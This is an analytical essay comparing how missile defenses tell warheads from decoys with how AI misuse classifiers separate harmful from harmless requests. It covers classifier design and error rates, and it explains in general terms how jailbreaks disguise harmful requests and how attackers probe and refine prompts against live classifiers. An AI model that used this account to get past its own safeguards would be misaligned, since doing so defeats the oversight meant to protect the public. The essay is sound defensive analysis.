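# Missile-defense decoys as a precedent for inputs that fool AI misuse classifiers

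## Why decoys are hard to tell from warheads, and what misuse classifiers do

Ballistic missile defense tries to destroy a missile, or the warhead it carries, before the warhead reaches its target. The United States relies mainly on interceptors to defend against long-range nuclear missiles. These interceptors try to hit the warhead while it coasts through space. An attacker can release decoys, harmless objects that resemble a warhead, so that the defense does not know what to hit. Engineers use the term "discrimination" for telling the warhead apart from the decoys. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades. Yet they expect that, for the next 15 years, the current system will not reliably protect against more than a small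 number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

Companies that run large AI models also have to sort harmful requests from harmless ones, because most users want ordinary help but a few want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The companies use misuse classifiers, automated systems that read the requests, the model's answers, or both, and block or reroute whatever looks harmful. Harmful and harmless requests can look alike, and an adversary can choose wording that disguises a harmful one.

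If decades of work have not enabled radars to pick out a warhead among decoys, classifiers may never reliably pick out a harmful request. Whether that follows depends on how each system works and which errors an adversary can cause.

### The flight of a warhead

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), from a study group chaired by Lamb and co-chaired by Grego, uses a North Korean attack on the United States as its test case. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to travel the 11,000 kilometers to Boston. The boost phase lasts for the first three to five minutes, while the engines burn and the missile climbs as a single object with a bright exhaust plume. The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The missile releases its warhead, and everything coasts through space under gravity alone for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase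 begins at re-entry, about 100 kilometers up, and lasts less than a minute.

A warhead travels with the spent final stage, the modules that steered and released it, scraps of insulation, debris from separation, and anything the attacker has added on purpose. This whole collection is called the threat cloud. Even without decoys, the defense would have to work out which object is the warhead, because a discarded rocket part can look much like one to radar and infrared sensors.

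In the boost phase, the defense doesn't have to tell the warhead from the decoys because they are all still inside one large, bright target. But an interceptor has to reach that target within two to four minutes of launch. The American Physical Society study group estimated that a defense based in orbit would need at least 1,600 interceptors to stop a single fast-burning North Korean missile. In the terminal phase, time is so short that interceptors can protect only a city or a base close to their launchers. Midcourse gives the defense twenty minutes or more, and a few dozen interceptors can in principle cover a continent, but they have to find the warhead in the threat cloud. The US National Academies reviewed the program for Congress in 2012 and concluded, in a passage the group quotes, that no practical defense "can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination".

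The US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Satellites and forward radars detect a launch within about a minute. Other radars track the cloud and try to tell the objects in it apart. The system then fires interceptors, each of which releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys its target by ramming it. An infrared sensor on the kill vehicle observes the cloud, and a computer compares the readings with stored information about how the warhead should look. The sensor first detects the objects about a minute before impact, as points of light, and their shapes become visible only in the last few seconds. In outline, this is a classifier, because it compares measurements with an expectation and labels each object accordingly.

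The US Missile Defense Agency disputes the physicists' assessment. It told Science News, for the article *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*, that the study relied on older data and unclassified reports, which miss recent upgrades, and that the system can defend the country against a missile attack by a "rogue nation". Outsiders cannot check the classified part of that reply. But the agency is objecting to the assessment of its equipment, which is still limited by some undisputed physics.

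### Why weight does not show in space

A warhead is heavy and many decoys are light, so weight would seem to be the obvious way to tell them apart. In a vacuum it has no effect on the path. Earth pulls on an object with a force

F = GMm/r²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is Earth's mass, m is the object's mass and r is the distance from Earth's center. Acceleration is force divided by the object's own mass:

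a = F/m = GM/r²

The object's mass, m, cancels out of the formula. At an altitude of 1,000 kilometers, the acceleration is about 7.3 meters per second squared for both a warhead and a scrap of insulation. Two objects that start to coast from the same place at the same velocity therefore stay together. James Wells, a physicist who co-chaired the study group, told Science News that "different objects of different mass travel exactly the same". In practice, the objects leave the missile at slightly different speeds, so they slowly spread out. How far each one drifts depends on the speed at which it left, and its path while coasting gives no further clue to its mass.

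Air changes this. The force of drag on a moving object is ½ρv²C_dA, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, A is the area it presents to the flow, and C_d is a number that depends on its shape. Mass does not appear in the force, so it does not cancel when one divides by it:

deceleration = ρv²C_dA/(2m)

If two objects have the same size and shape but one has a hundredth of the other's mass, the lighter one decelerates a hundred times as fast at the same speed in the same air. It falls behind, and radar can detect the lag. In space, the air density ρ is practically zero, so drag is too, and radar can't tell the objects apart by how much they slow.

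The atmosphere thus separates light decoys from warheads without any effort by the defense. But re-entry begins at about 100 kilometers, where the air is still extremely thin, and according to the American Physical Society group, the atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. By then, the defense can use this information only if it has an interceptor stationed near the target.

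The same formula explains why the records of Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot are a poor guide to defense against long-range missiles. Those systems intercept inside the atmosphere, where light decoys cannot keep up with the warheads they imitate. A defense that operates in space has to rely on other measurements: how strongly an object reflects radar, how much heat it gives off, how bright it looks, and how it spins or tumbles. These mostly depend on the object's surface, shape and motion, all of which the attacker can influence. Whether any amount of measurement could overcome this depends on the limits of detectors in general.

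### Kinds of countermeasure

Countermeasures in the midcourse phase either confuse the defense's sensors or attack them. Among those that confuse sensors, the American Physical Society group lists decoys that imitate the warhead, mixes of objects made to differ from one another so that the defense has no fixed pattern to look for, fragments of a deliberately broken-up rocket stage, and chaff and jammers, which interfere with radar. An attacker can also conceal the warhead or change its appearance so that it no longer matches what the defense expects. Public reports call this anti-simulation, since the warhead is made to resemble a decoy. Attacks on the sensors range from strikes on radar sites to high-altitude nuclear explosions, which can blind radar and infrared sensors over a wide area. An attacker can also launch many missiles at once.

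*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, makes the same distinction between imitating and disguising a warhead. It adds a category that matters for the comparison with AI, the "traffic decoy". Traffic decoys are poor copies of a warhead used in large numbers, which one Cold War source called "fairly elegant garbage". Close inspection would expose them, so they can work only when the defense lacks the time or sensors to inspect every object closely.

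Analysts disagree about how easily a country can build these countermeasures. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (February 2026), two physicists at MIT wrote that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can also build decoys. The study group likewise thought effective countermeasures were probably widely available, though it granted that the details of what North Korea has developed are not public. CSIS disagrees, arguing that the American, Soviet and British programs took years of costly flight tests and often disappointed their own engineers. That history doesn't challenge the fact that light and heavy objects follow the same path in space. The two sides differ on whether an attacker could come to trust a decoy without testing it where the enemy can watch. Much of the argument about missile defense consists of one side discussing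 whether a decoy should work in principle and the other discussing whether a government would stake a nuclear attack on it.

### What a misuse classifier reads and what it can do

A misuse classifier is typically a smaller AI system that runs beside the main model. Its developers begin with written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which the AI company Anthropic announced its version of the method, gives the example of rules that permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. An AI model then writes large numbers of sample requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, in various languages and styles. The developers train the classifier on these samples, adding plainly harmless requests so that it does not learn to flag everything.

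*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that reads only the request and one that reads only the answer as the model produces it. Because neither reads the two together, the pair can miss an answer that looks harmless by itself but is dangerous as a reply to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The newer design also costs less to run, because a cheap check covers all traffic and sends only the content it flags to an expensive one.

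Some detectors, called probes, read the main model's activations instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, presents probes as a way to reduce the delay and extra computation that text-reading monitors add. It also describes separate monitors of requests and responses as already standard for frontier models, the most capable ones on the market.

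Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented example of a model deployed with misuse classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services, and stored memory. Text that the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block.

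When a classifier fires, the system can refuse before the model writes anything, cut an answer off partway, or fall back, meaning that a less capable model answers instead. For Fable 5, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice of the switch. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a weaker answer, which is much better than none. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement on Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5.

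A flag can also have consequences later. Anthropic analyzes patterns of use after the fact. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A missile defense can't reassess the sender later in this way. When the time for observation runs out, it has to fire at an object or let it pass.

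The classifier is one of several safeguards. Anthropic also lists access controls, offline monitoring and training the model to decline dangerous requests, so the model may still refuse a request that the classifier misses.

### Counting the errors

Both systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the defense treats a harmless item as harmful, such as when it fires an interceptor at a decoy or blocks a chemistry student's harmless question. A miss occurs when the defense treats a harmful item as harmless. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the defense catches, and the base rate is the share of all items that are harmful.

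The table shows an invented case. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful (a base rate of 0.1%). The classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 (hits) | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false positives) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

This classifier is good by most standards, but only about 9% of the requests it flags are harmful, because the base rate is so low. If 10,000 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, the same classifier would flag 9,500 of them along with 900 harmless ones, and 91% of its flags would be correct. A threat cloud with one warhead and nine convincing decoys has a base rate of 10%, a hundred times the rate in the table. Missile defense is hard because the decoys closely resemble warheads and each interceptor is expensive, whereas misuse classification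 is more often hard because so much of the traffic is harmless.

Developers can move the threshold at which a classifier fires so that it misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, or the reverse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon researchers still found a way around the safeguards in June 2026, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

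In August, Anthropic went in the other direction for biology, changing its classifier to flag fewer requests. It rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks as a result. Anthropic attributes the drop to a classifier that separates harmless from dual-use requests more finely, and it checked that the new version still generally fires on dangerous material. If that explanation is right, the classifier got better at telling the two kinds of request apart and did not just become more lenient. The drop in fallbacks alone can't show this, because a more lenient classifier would also produce one.

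On an English benchmark, the smaller version of an open classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), missed 9.5% of harmful items and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its developers reviewed the errors and found that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmark's labels, while nearly all the false positives were real errors. With the labels corrected, the miss rate was 3.1% and the false-positive rate 3.2%. For another classifier, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of the false positives were prompts that arguably did deserve a flag. No one disputes what counts as a warhead, but careful people disagree about which requests are harmful, and a classifier can be no more exact than the labels its developers train and test it on.

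Many false positives involve no adversary. *GLiGuard* misclassified figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down" as threats, and sometimes flagged questions about family gatherings or romantic interest. After the launch of Fable 5, SC Media relayed a complaint from the security specialist Matt Suiche that asking the model to "write secure code" set off its safeguards. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Like launch debris, these requests confuse the defense without being designed to.

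### Decoy and disguise

In this comparison between missiles and AI, a decoy is a harmless thing meant to be mistaken for a harmful one. If it works, the result is a false positive. An attacker can also cause a miss by disguising the harmful thing itself so that the defense lets it through. People often use "decoy" loosely for anything that fools a detector, but the comparison needs the narrower meaning to keep these two errors separate.

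Computer security researchers have long had names for roughly this distinction. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) sets out a taxonomy in which an integrity violation gets malicious items accepted as legitimate, as a disguise does. An availability violation denies legitimate users access, for instance by getting their requests classified as malicious. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) defines availability violations more broadly, as causing so many false negatives and false positives that normal operation breaks down. Decoys fit this second definition only partly, because the attacker isn't trying to deny anyone a service. The false positives that decoys cause are a way to get the warhead through, by drawing off interceptors or leaving the defense unsure where to aim.

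For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a cloud of decoys would be a flood of harmless requests that look harmful. This would increase the number of false positives, but it would not by itself lower the hit rate on harmful requests unless it exhausted something the defense needs, such as human reviewers' time. The 2014 paper, which used malicious PDF detection as its example, mentions attacks on availability that don't tamper with the classifier's training. It sets them aside as possible in some applications but not of current interest.

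A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks disguise the request, which remains harmful. Anthropic describes sophisticated actors who try to make "dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits". This is essentially anti-simulation, in which a warhead is disguised as a decoy. The company grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow one unlocks a particular harmful behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. A classifier may check the model's answer as well as the request, and a warhead faces no equivalent of that second check.

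Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its help page. A fee for each blocked attempt would make it more expensive to flood the classifiers with decoys or to try one disguise after another until one gets through.

Dual-use requests fit neither description. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with such work could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. In cybersecurity, a tester hired to break into a company's network and a criminal trying to do the same can send a model identical requests, without either disguising anything. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Better sensors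 could, at least in principle, show whether an object in a threat cloud is a warhead, whoever launched it, but a closer reading of a dual-use request may not show whether it is legitimate. For now, Anthropic blocks many such requests on Fable 5, and it is developing programs that give vetted professionals wider access.

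## Three views on whether the precedent applies

The evidence supports only part of the common claim that missile defense doesn't work, and predictions about AI should rest on that part. Public documents show that nobody has demonstrated a defense that can pick out a warhead among realistic countermeasures. They also give good reasons to expect the current US system to fail at this in a war. But no country has ever fired a long-range nuclear missile at the United States, so the system has never faced a real attack, and the documents don't prove that a better one would have to fail.

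### What the missile record shows

The American Physical Society study group asked whether the United States could stop a single North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It left out harder cases, such as missiles with several warheads, warheads that maneuver, and everything in the Russian and Chinese arsenals. Even for this easier problem, the group concluded that no existing system had proved effective against a realistic long-range attack. It judged that the midcourse system's effectiveness in battle "is likely to be low". A carefully engineered new interceptor might fix some of the system's reliability problems, but the group expects that telling warheads from decoys will remain an unsolved problem.

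In October 2026, Lamb and Grego wrote that no US system had demonstrated that it could intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The midcourse system has hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests, but as of 2021 none of its flight tests had included complex countermeasures. Tests without such countermeasures can't show that the system would fail against them. The physicists instead base their prediction of failure mainly on how objects behave in a vacuum and on the limits of the system's sensors.

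The Pentagon's own test office is more favorable. In a finding that the study group quotes, the office says that the system, with its full set of sensors, has shown it can defend the country against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". The study group partly agrees, and says the system may have some capability against one or a few missiles with countermeasures of the kind its designers expected. Much of the dispute is therefore about which countermeasures an attacker would have. The group cites a 1999 US intelligence assessment, which concluded that emerging missile states would probably have their own countermeasures by the time they flight-tested a long-range missile, and suggested that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell them the technology.

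It is harder to explain why discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys, has remained a problem for so long. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* attributes the failure of early systems partly to imprecise guidance, poor sensors, weak computers and difficulty with discrimination. Guidance has since improved enough for one object to ram another in space at several kilometers per second. Discrimination is still a problem, which suggests that it is a harder kind of problem than guidance.

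But the program was also badly run. In 1998 a panel led by General Larry Welch warned of a "rush to failure". In 2002 the George W. Bush administration still ordered the midcourse system into service by 2004 and exempted it from the Pentagon's usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it. The Missile Defense Agency installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. In 2012 the National Academies proposed a redesign in which several high-resolution radars and infrared sensors would watch the threat cloud together for a long time, but the Defense Department chose smaller improvements to the existing system.

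The United States has therefore spent decades on a hard problem without trying the approach that its own reviewers thought most promising, so nobody knows how well that approach would have worked. If physics is the main cause of the difficulties, the record applies to AI only if text has some property that works like the vacuum of space. If they result mainly from deadlines and weak testing, the record could apply to any organization under similar pressure.

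### The case for the defense

The Missile Defense Agency rejected the study group's conclusions when the first version came out, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022), and it still rejects them. Collins (2026), the general who directs the agency, told a House subcommittee in April that its "battle-proven" systems had saved thousands of lives in the past year. In a statement to the Senate, Collins (2024) wrote that the midcourse system "has protected the U.S. homeland" from long-range missiles. Nobody has fired one at the United States, so the statement can only mean that the system stood ready or deterred an attack.

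Missile defenses have succeeded in combat, but under conditions unlike an attack that uses decoys. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) reports that Israel and its allies had warning and time to prepare for Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024, and that they intercepted 70% to 80% of the medium-range ballistic missiles. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* describes a later exchange in which Israel defended an area about the size of New Jersey against missiles with few, if any, meaningful countermeasures. Success against such missiles shows that interceptors can hit what they aim at, but it is very little evidence that they would aim at the right object in a cloud of decoys.

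The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, has made a fuller case. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, wrote that successes in Ukraine and the Middle East "have proven these critics wrong". Those critics had argued that better defenses would lead adversaries to build more missiles, so the remark doesn't address the physicists' argument about decoys. Peters (2026), in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, conceded that the country has "extremely limited midcourse defense" against advanced Chinese and Russian missiles, and blamed the shifting priorities of successive governments.

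Peters has a better argument about the value of an imperfect defense. If an adversary wants to destroy six critical targets, a defense that stops only some of the missiles will still save some of the targets. An adversary who can't be sure of success may also decide not to attack. The study group acknowledged that a limited defense might help deter attacks but did not study the question. Peters could be right about this even if the physicists are right about decoys.

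Other advocates want a smaller system with more layers. The Atlantic Council's *First We Will Defend the Homeland* (2025), by Robert Soofer, proposes backing up the midcourse interceptors with two existing systems, the Navy's SM-3 interceptors and the Army's THAAD. Each layer leaves fewer targets for the next, and a countermeasure that fools the first may not fool the second. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution called the proposal a more realistic alternative to the Trump administration's plans, according to the Atlantic Council.

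Whether layers help depends on why each one fails. Suppose a defense makes n attempts to destroy a warhead, each with an independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and four attempts, this comes to about 94%. Now suppose that all four attempts rely on the same judgment about which object is the warhead, and that this judgment is right with probability q. The chance of success becomes

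q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If q is also 0.5, the chance falls to about 47%, and adding interceptors can't raise it above 50%. The American Physical Society group also notes that more interceptors don't help if they all fail because the defense can't identify the warhead.

Soofer's layers are only partly independent in this sense. The SM-3 also intercepts in space, so it would face the same cloud of objects, though perhaps with different sensors. THAAD could engage warheads as they reenter the atmosphere, which slows light decoys, but each battery protects a small area, so covering the country would take many. Soofer doesn't treat discrimination as solved. The report recommends more funding for research on it and criticizes the fall in science and technology's share of the Missile Defense Agency's budget, which was below 1% in 2024.

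Lamb and Grego reply that even a limited attack could be hard to defend against. In two examples they take from Soofer's report, a single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, and a rogue Russian submarine crew could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads in total. Such attacks would involve fewer missiles than a full-scale attack, but each missile could carry equally good countermeasures.

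### Golden Dome and the decoy problem

Golden Dome has made the argument more urgent. The program grew out of President Trump's January 2025 order for a defense against every kind of missile from any adversary. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guetlein announced a narrower first aim of stopping an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders. The Pentagon wants to complete this stage by 2028, mainly by linking systems it already has. Unless those systems get better at telling warheads from decoys, Golden Dome will start with the same difficulties.

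Interceptors in orbit were supposed to avoid decoys by hitting missiles during the boost phase. But the Pentagon and its contractors now also propose to use them in midcourse, the two MIT physicists wrote in Defense One. Each interceptor would then have perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target instead of less than three, and fewer would have to be in orbit, but they would face decoys again. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) add in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that highly effective countermeasures against a defense in orbit are "within easy reach" of adversaries like Russia and China.

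Some supporters of Golden Dome are worried about identification too. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, call it "the right program" but think people are neglecting its hardest problem, deciding what to shoot at. They found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that would turn sensor readings into a decision to fire. One of their examples is a January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, where a drone killed three soldiers. Nobody fired at the attacking drone, which arrived while a friendly one was returning. The defenders were already expecting a drone that looked much the same, so the attack didn't need a decoy.

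### The case that the precedent carries over

None of the authors named here compares midcourse discrimination with AI misuse classifiers, and nobody else appears to have done so in print. The three views below combine arguments from the two separate literatures. At least one person, Jeffrey Lewis, works in both fields. He wrote *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* with two co-authors and serves on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

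The first argument for applying the precedent is that both defenders have to judge threats from evidence the attacker controls. A missile defense detects how objects look and has to infer what they are, while the attacker decides how they look. A classifier receives text that a user has chosen and has to infer what the user will do with the answer. In both cases the defender prepares for what it expects, and the attacker then looks for something the defender didn't expect. The American Physical Society group contrasts missile defense with civilian research, where the problem usually stays the same while people work on it. A missile defense faces intelligent people who respond to each improvement, and so does a classifier.

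Imitation is also easier in AI, because anyone can reword a request, while a country that wants decoys must at least be able to build and launch a missile. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) describe attackers who use AI models to probe a system automatically, refine their prompts and judge the responses.

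These attackers can also practice on the real defense. North Korea can't fire a missile at Alaska to find out whether its decoys work, which is why CSIS doubts that a government would trust them. Someone trying to get past a classifier can submit a request and see whether it gets through, at the risk of losing an account. So the strongest reason for doubting missile decoys is much weaker for jailbreaks.

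Some older evidence comes from computer security, where researchers began studying ways to trick machine-learning detectors in the early 2000s, according to a National Academies account. In one case, a team fooled a detector of computer worms, programs that spread by themselves, by sending fake network traffic along with the real attack. This is closer to a missile decoy than most jailbreaks are, because harmless traffic accompanied the attack and caused the detector to miss it.

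People who work on AI safeguards don't claim to have solved the problem. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses". AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* says that determined attackers with deep technical expertise can still get past the newer safeguards. The website Educated Guesswork goes further, calling it "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users".

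Educated Guesswork, however, argues in part that such users can turn to open models, which anyone can run without a classifier. That is a good reason to doubt that classifiers can prevent all misuse, but it is irrelevant to whether they can recognize it. The missile-defense equivalent would be sending a nuclear weapon by underwater drone, which avoids the defense without fooling it.

The bigger weakness of this view is that the structure it describes is very common. Spam filters and fraud detectors also judge appearances that an adversary controls, and they are useful even though some spam and fraud gets through. An adversary's control over appearances makes defense difficult, but not hopeless by itself. Midcourse missile defense is harder because light decoys and heavy warheads travel alike in a vacuum, interceptors are few, and a single missed warhead can destroy a city. Someone who thinks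 the precedent applies has to show that misuse classifiers face similarly serious difficulties.

### The case that it does not carry over

Radar and infrared sensors mostly measure a warhead's exterior, which an attacker can change without making the warhead any less destructive. Text has no equivalent exterior, because a model can help with a request only if it can interpret what the user wants. A disguise that hid the meaning completely would make the request useless, so the attacker needs wording that the main model can interpret but the classifier cannot.

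That gap can exist because a classifier is usually less capable than the model it guards, though probes, which read the main model's activations, may narrow it. A classifier can also read the model's answer before the user does, which gives the defense another chance. However innocent the request looks, an answer that explains how to do something dangerous has to include the dangerous information. This argument is weakest for dual-use requests.

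*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) offers some support. Earlier evaluations had tried jailbreaks on models without the filters that a company would normally add. The paper tested them with filters on both the requests and the answers, and found that nearly every technique was detectable by at least one filter. This suggests that earlier work may have overestimated how well the attacks succeed in practice. But a technique that one filter detects may still get past another, and an attacker has to beat only the filters on the product they are attacking. Researchers can also test only the techniques they know about.

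A classifier can also be used again after it blocks a request, whereas an interceptor for the midcourse system costs about $70 million and works once. A commander with 44 interceptors therefore can't fire at every doubtful object. An AI company can block many doubtful requests, because a mistaken block can annoy a user but doesn't reduce the classifier's ability to block the next request.

Developers can also change a classifier quickly. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic can update its filters by changing the written document that lists the kinds of harm to prevent. But the next interceptor for the midcourse system is not due to enter service until 2030, according to the Arms Control Association. Engineers can improve missile-defense software, and CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* describes one version that was to include better discrimination. However, new software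 can only make better use of what the radars and infrared sensors measure, while an AI developer can replace the whole detector.

Fast repairs help only when the developer knows that its safeguards have failed. A missile that gets through is obvious, but a successful jailbreak may look like any other conversation. Anthropic repaired the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June after Amazon researchers found it. A criminal who found the same weakness would have had good reason to keep it secret, and the repair might have come much later.

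### The case that the lessons carry over and the physics does not

A third view accepts much of both arguments. Physics makes decoys and warheads move alike as they coast through space, but nothing similar forces harmful and harmless requests to look alike. Still, much of the missile-defense record concerns money, deadlines and tests, and that part could apply to any kind of defense.

The American Physical Society group writes that the advantage at any moment depends on what the defense costs, what it costs the attacker to evade it, and how much each side is willing to spend. This argument doesn't depend on decoys flying in a vacuum. By this measure, a defender can stop every attack and still be at a disadvantage. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of the Red Sea, where warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones. For an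 AI company, the relevant costs would include new classifiers, human review, and the revenue lost when customers leave because the model keeps refusing harmless requests.

The lessons about testing are more specific. *Missile Defense Systems* (2022), a policy statement from the board of the American Physical Society, recommends judging missile defenses by rigorous tests "under conditions expected in the real world" and by regular independent review. In 2010 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, recommended that the Missile Defense Agency give outside laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge of its programs. These groups could then review the programs critically and act as a "Red Team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies also use red teams to find weaknesses, and they too have to decide how much the testers should know.

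The study group also says that tests are the most visible evidence that the missile defense works, so the agency has a strong interest in passing them and a reason to avoid making them harder. An AI company that publishes its classifier's scores has a similar conflict, because it wants to know about every weakness but also wants to report a good score.

The missile program is instructive because the people in charge had been told many times to count costs and test honestly, lessons that may strike any security engineer as too obvious to need a precedent. Independent reviewers warned about serious problems in 1998, 2010, 2011 and 2012, and in 2025 the study group wrote that some of these problems had received attention but none had a solution. Good advice was evidently not enough when leaders wanted a system in place quickly.

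A more serious objection is that the differences in scale may change the lessons. One flight test of the midcourse system costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency has carried out only 20 intercept tests in 25 years. A developer can run thousands of requests through a classifier in a day. AI developers may avoid the missile program's mistakes without much effort if it tested badly mainly because testing was expensive, but cheaper tests won't help them as much if the reason was that failure was embarrassing.

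### Where the views part

Five points decide how much of the missile precedent applies to AI.

- Separability is whether harmful and harmless items differ in some way that the defense can observe. Carrying the whole precedent over requires that an attacker can remove or hide the difference in text, as in space. The opposing case requires that harmful meaning stays visible somewhere in the request, the answer or the model's activations.
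- Scarce resources are whatever the defense uses up when it reacts to a look-alike. Interceptors run out. Classifiers don't, but reviewers' time and users' patience might.
- The number of misses that harm requires may differ enormously. One nuclear warhead is enough to destroy a city, whereas a person who gets one forbidden answer from a model may still be a long way from being able to hurt anyone.
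- The speed and cost of adaptation matter on both sides. Developers can retrain a classifier far faster than the Pentagon can build an interceptor, but attackers can also rewrite a prompt far faster than a country can design a decoy.
- The worth of tests depends on whether the testers try what a real adversary would try. AI developers can test far more often than the Missile Defense Agency, and outsiders can attack the system actually in use. It is less clear that a good score against known jailbreaks predicts how a classifier will do against one that nobody has seen.

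## Whether harmful and harmless inputs can be told apart

A detector can tell two things apart only if the signals it receives from them differ. If a warhead and a decoy return the same radar echoes, a faster computer won't separate them. Likewise, a classifier can't distinguish an honest user from a dangerous one if it receives the same words from both. Statisticians have an exact form of this limit, which applies to both cases and helps show which improvements could help.

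### A limit on every detector

Suppose a detector makes one observation, x, of each item. For a radar, x might be a series of echoes, and for a classifier it might be the full text of a request. Let P(x) be the share of harmful items that produce x, and Q(x) the share of harmless items that produce it.

The total variation distance, d, measures how much the two kinds of item differ in appearance. To find it, take any set of possible observations, and subtract the share of harmless items that fall in the set from the share of harmful items that do. The distance is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if the two kinds of item look exactly alike to the detector, and 1 if they never look alike. The best set contains every observation that is more common among harmful items, so

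d = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)], over every x with P(x) > Q(x)

Let φ(x) be the probability that the detector flags an item after observing x. Every detector, however clever, amounts to some choice of φ, and φ always lies between 0 and 1. The hit rate H and the false-positive rate F are then

H = Σ φ(x)P(x)

F = Σ φ(x)Q(x)

and their difference is

H − F = Σ φ(x)[P(x) − Q(x)]

Some terms in this sum are negative, because some observations are more common among harmless items. Leaving those terms out can only make the sum larger. In the terms that remain, φ(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most d. Therefore

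H − F ≤ d

If the distance is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of harmless items, it can catch at most 11% of harmful ones. To catch half of the harmful items, it would have to flag at least 40% of harmless ones. At a distance of 0, a detector can do no better than flagging items at random, so one that flags 20% of harmless items catches at most 20% of harmful ones.

A distance of 0.1 could arise if one harmful item in ten had a mark that no harmless item had, while the other nine looked just like harmless items. A detector could flag every marked item, but it would have to guess about the rest.

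Better software can bring a detector closer to the limit but not past it. Going further takes a new kind of observation, or more observations of the same kind. If n looks at an object are independent, and each has a distance d, the distance for all of them together is at most

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Ten looks with a distance of 0.1 each could raise the total distance to as much as 0.65, but if each look has a distance of 0, the total stays at 0 even after a thousand. Successive looks are seldom fully independent, though, because an object with the right shape at one moment will probably still have it a second later.

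The distance also depends on what the adversary does. A country that attacks with missiles builds both the warhead and the decoys, so it can change either one until they match. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model controls only the harmful requests, so they have to make those resemble the harmless requests that other people already send. This helps the defender wherever honest users have no reason to ask for anything close to the dangerous material.

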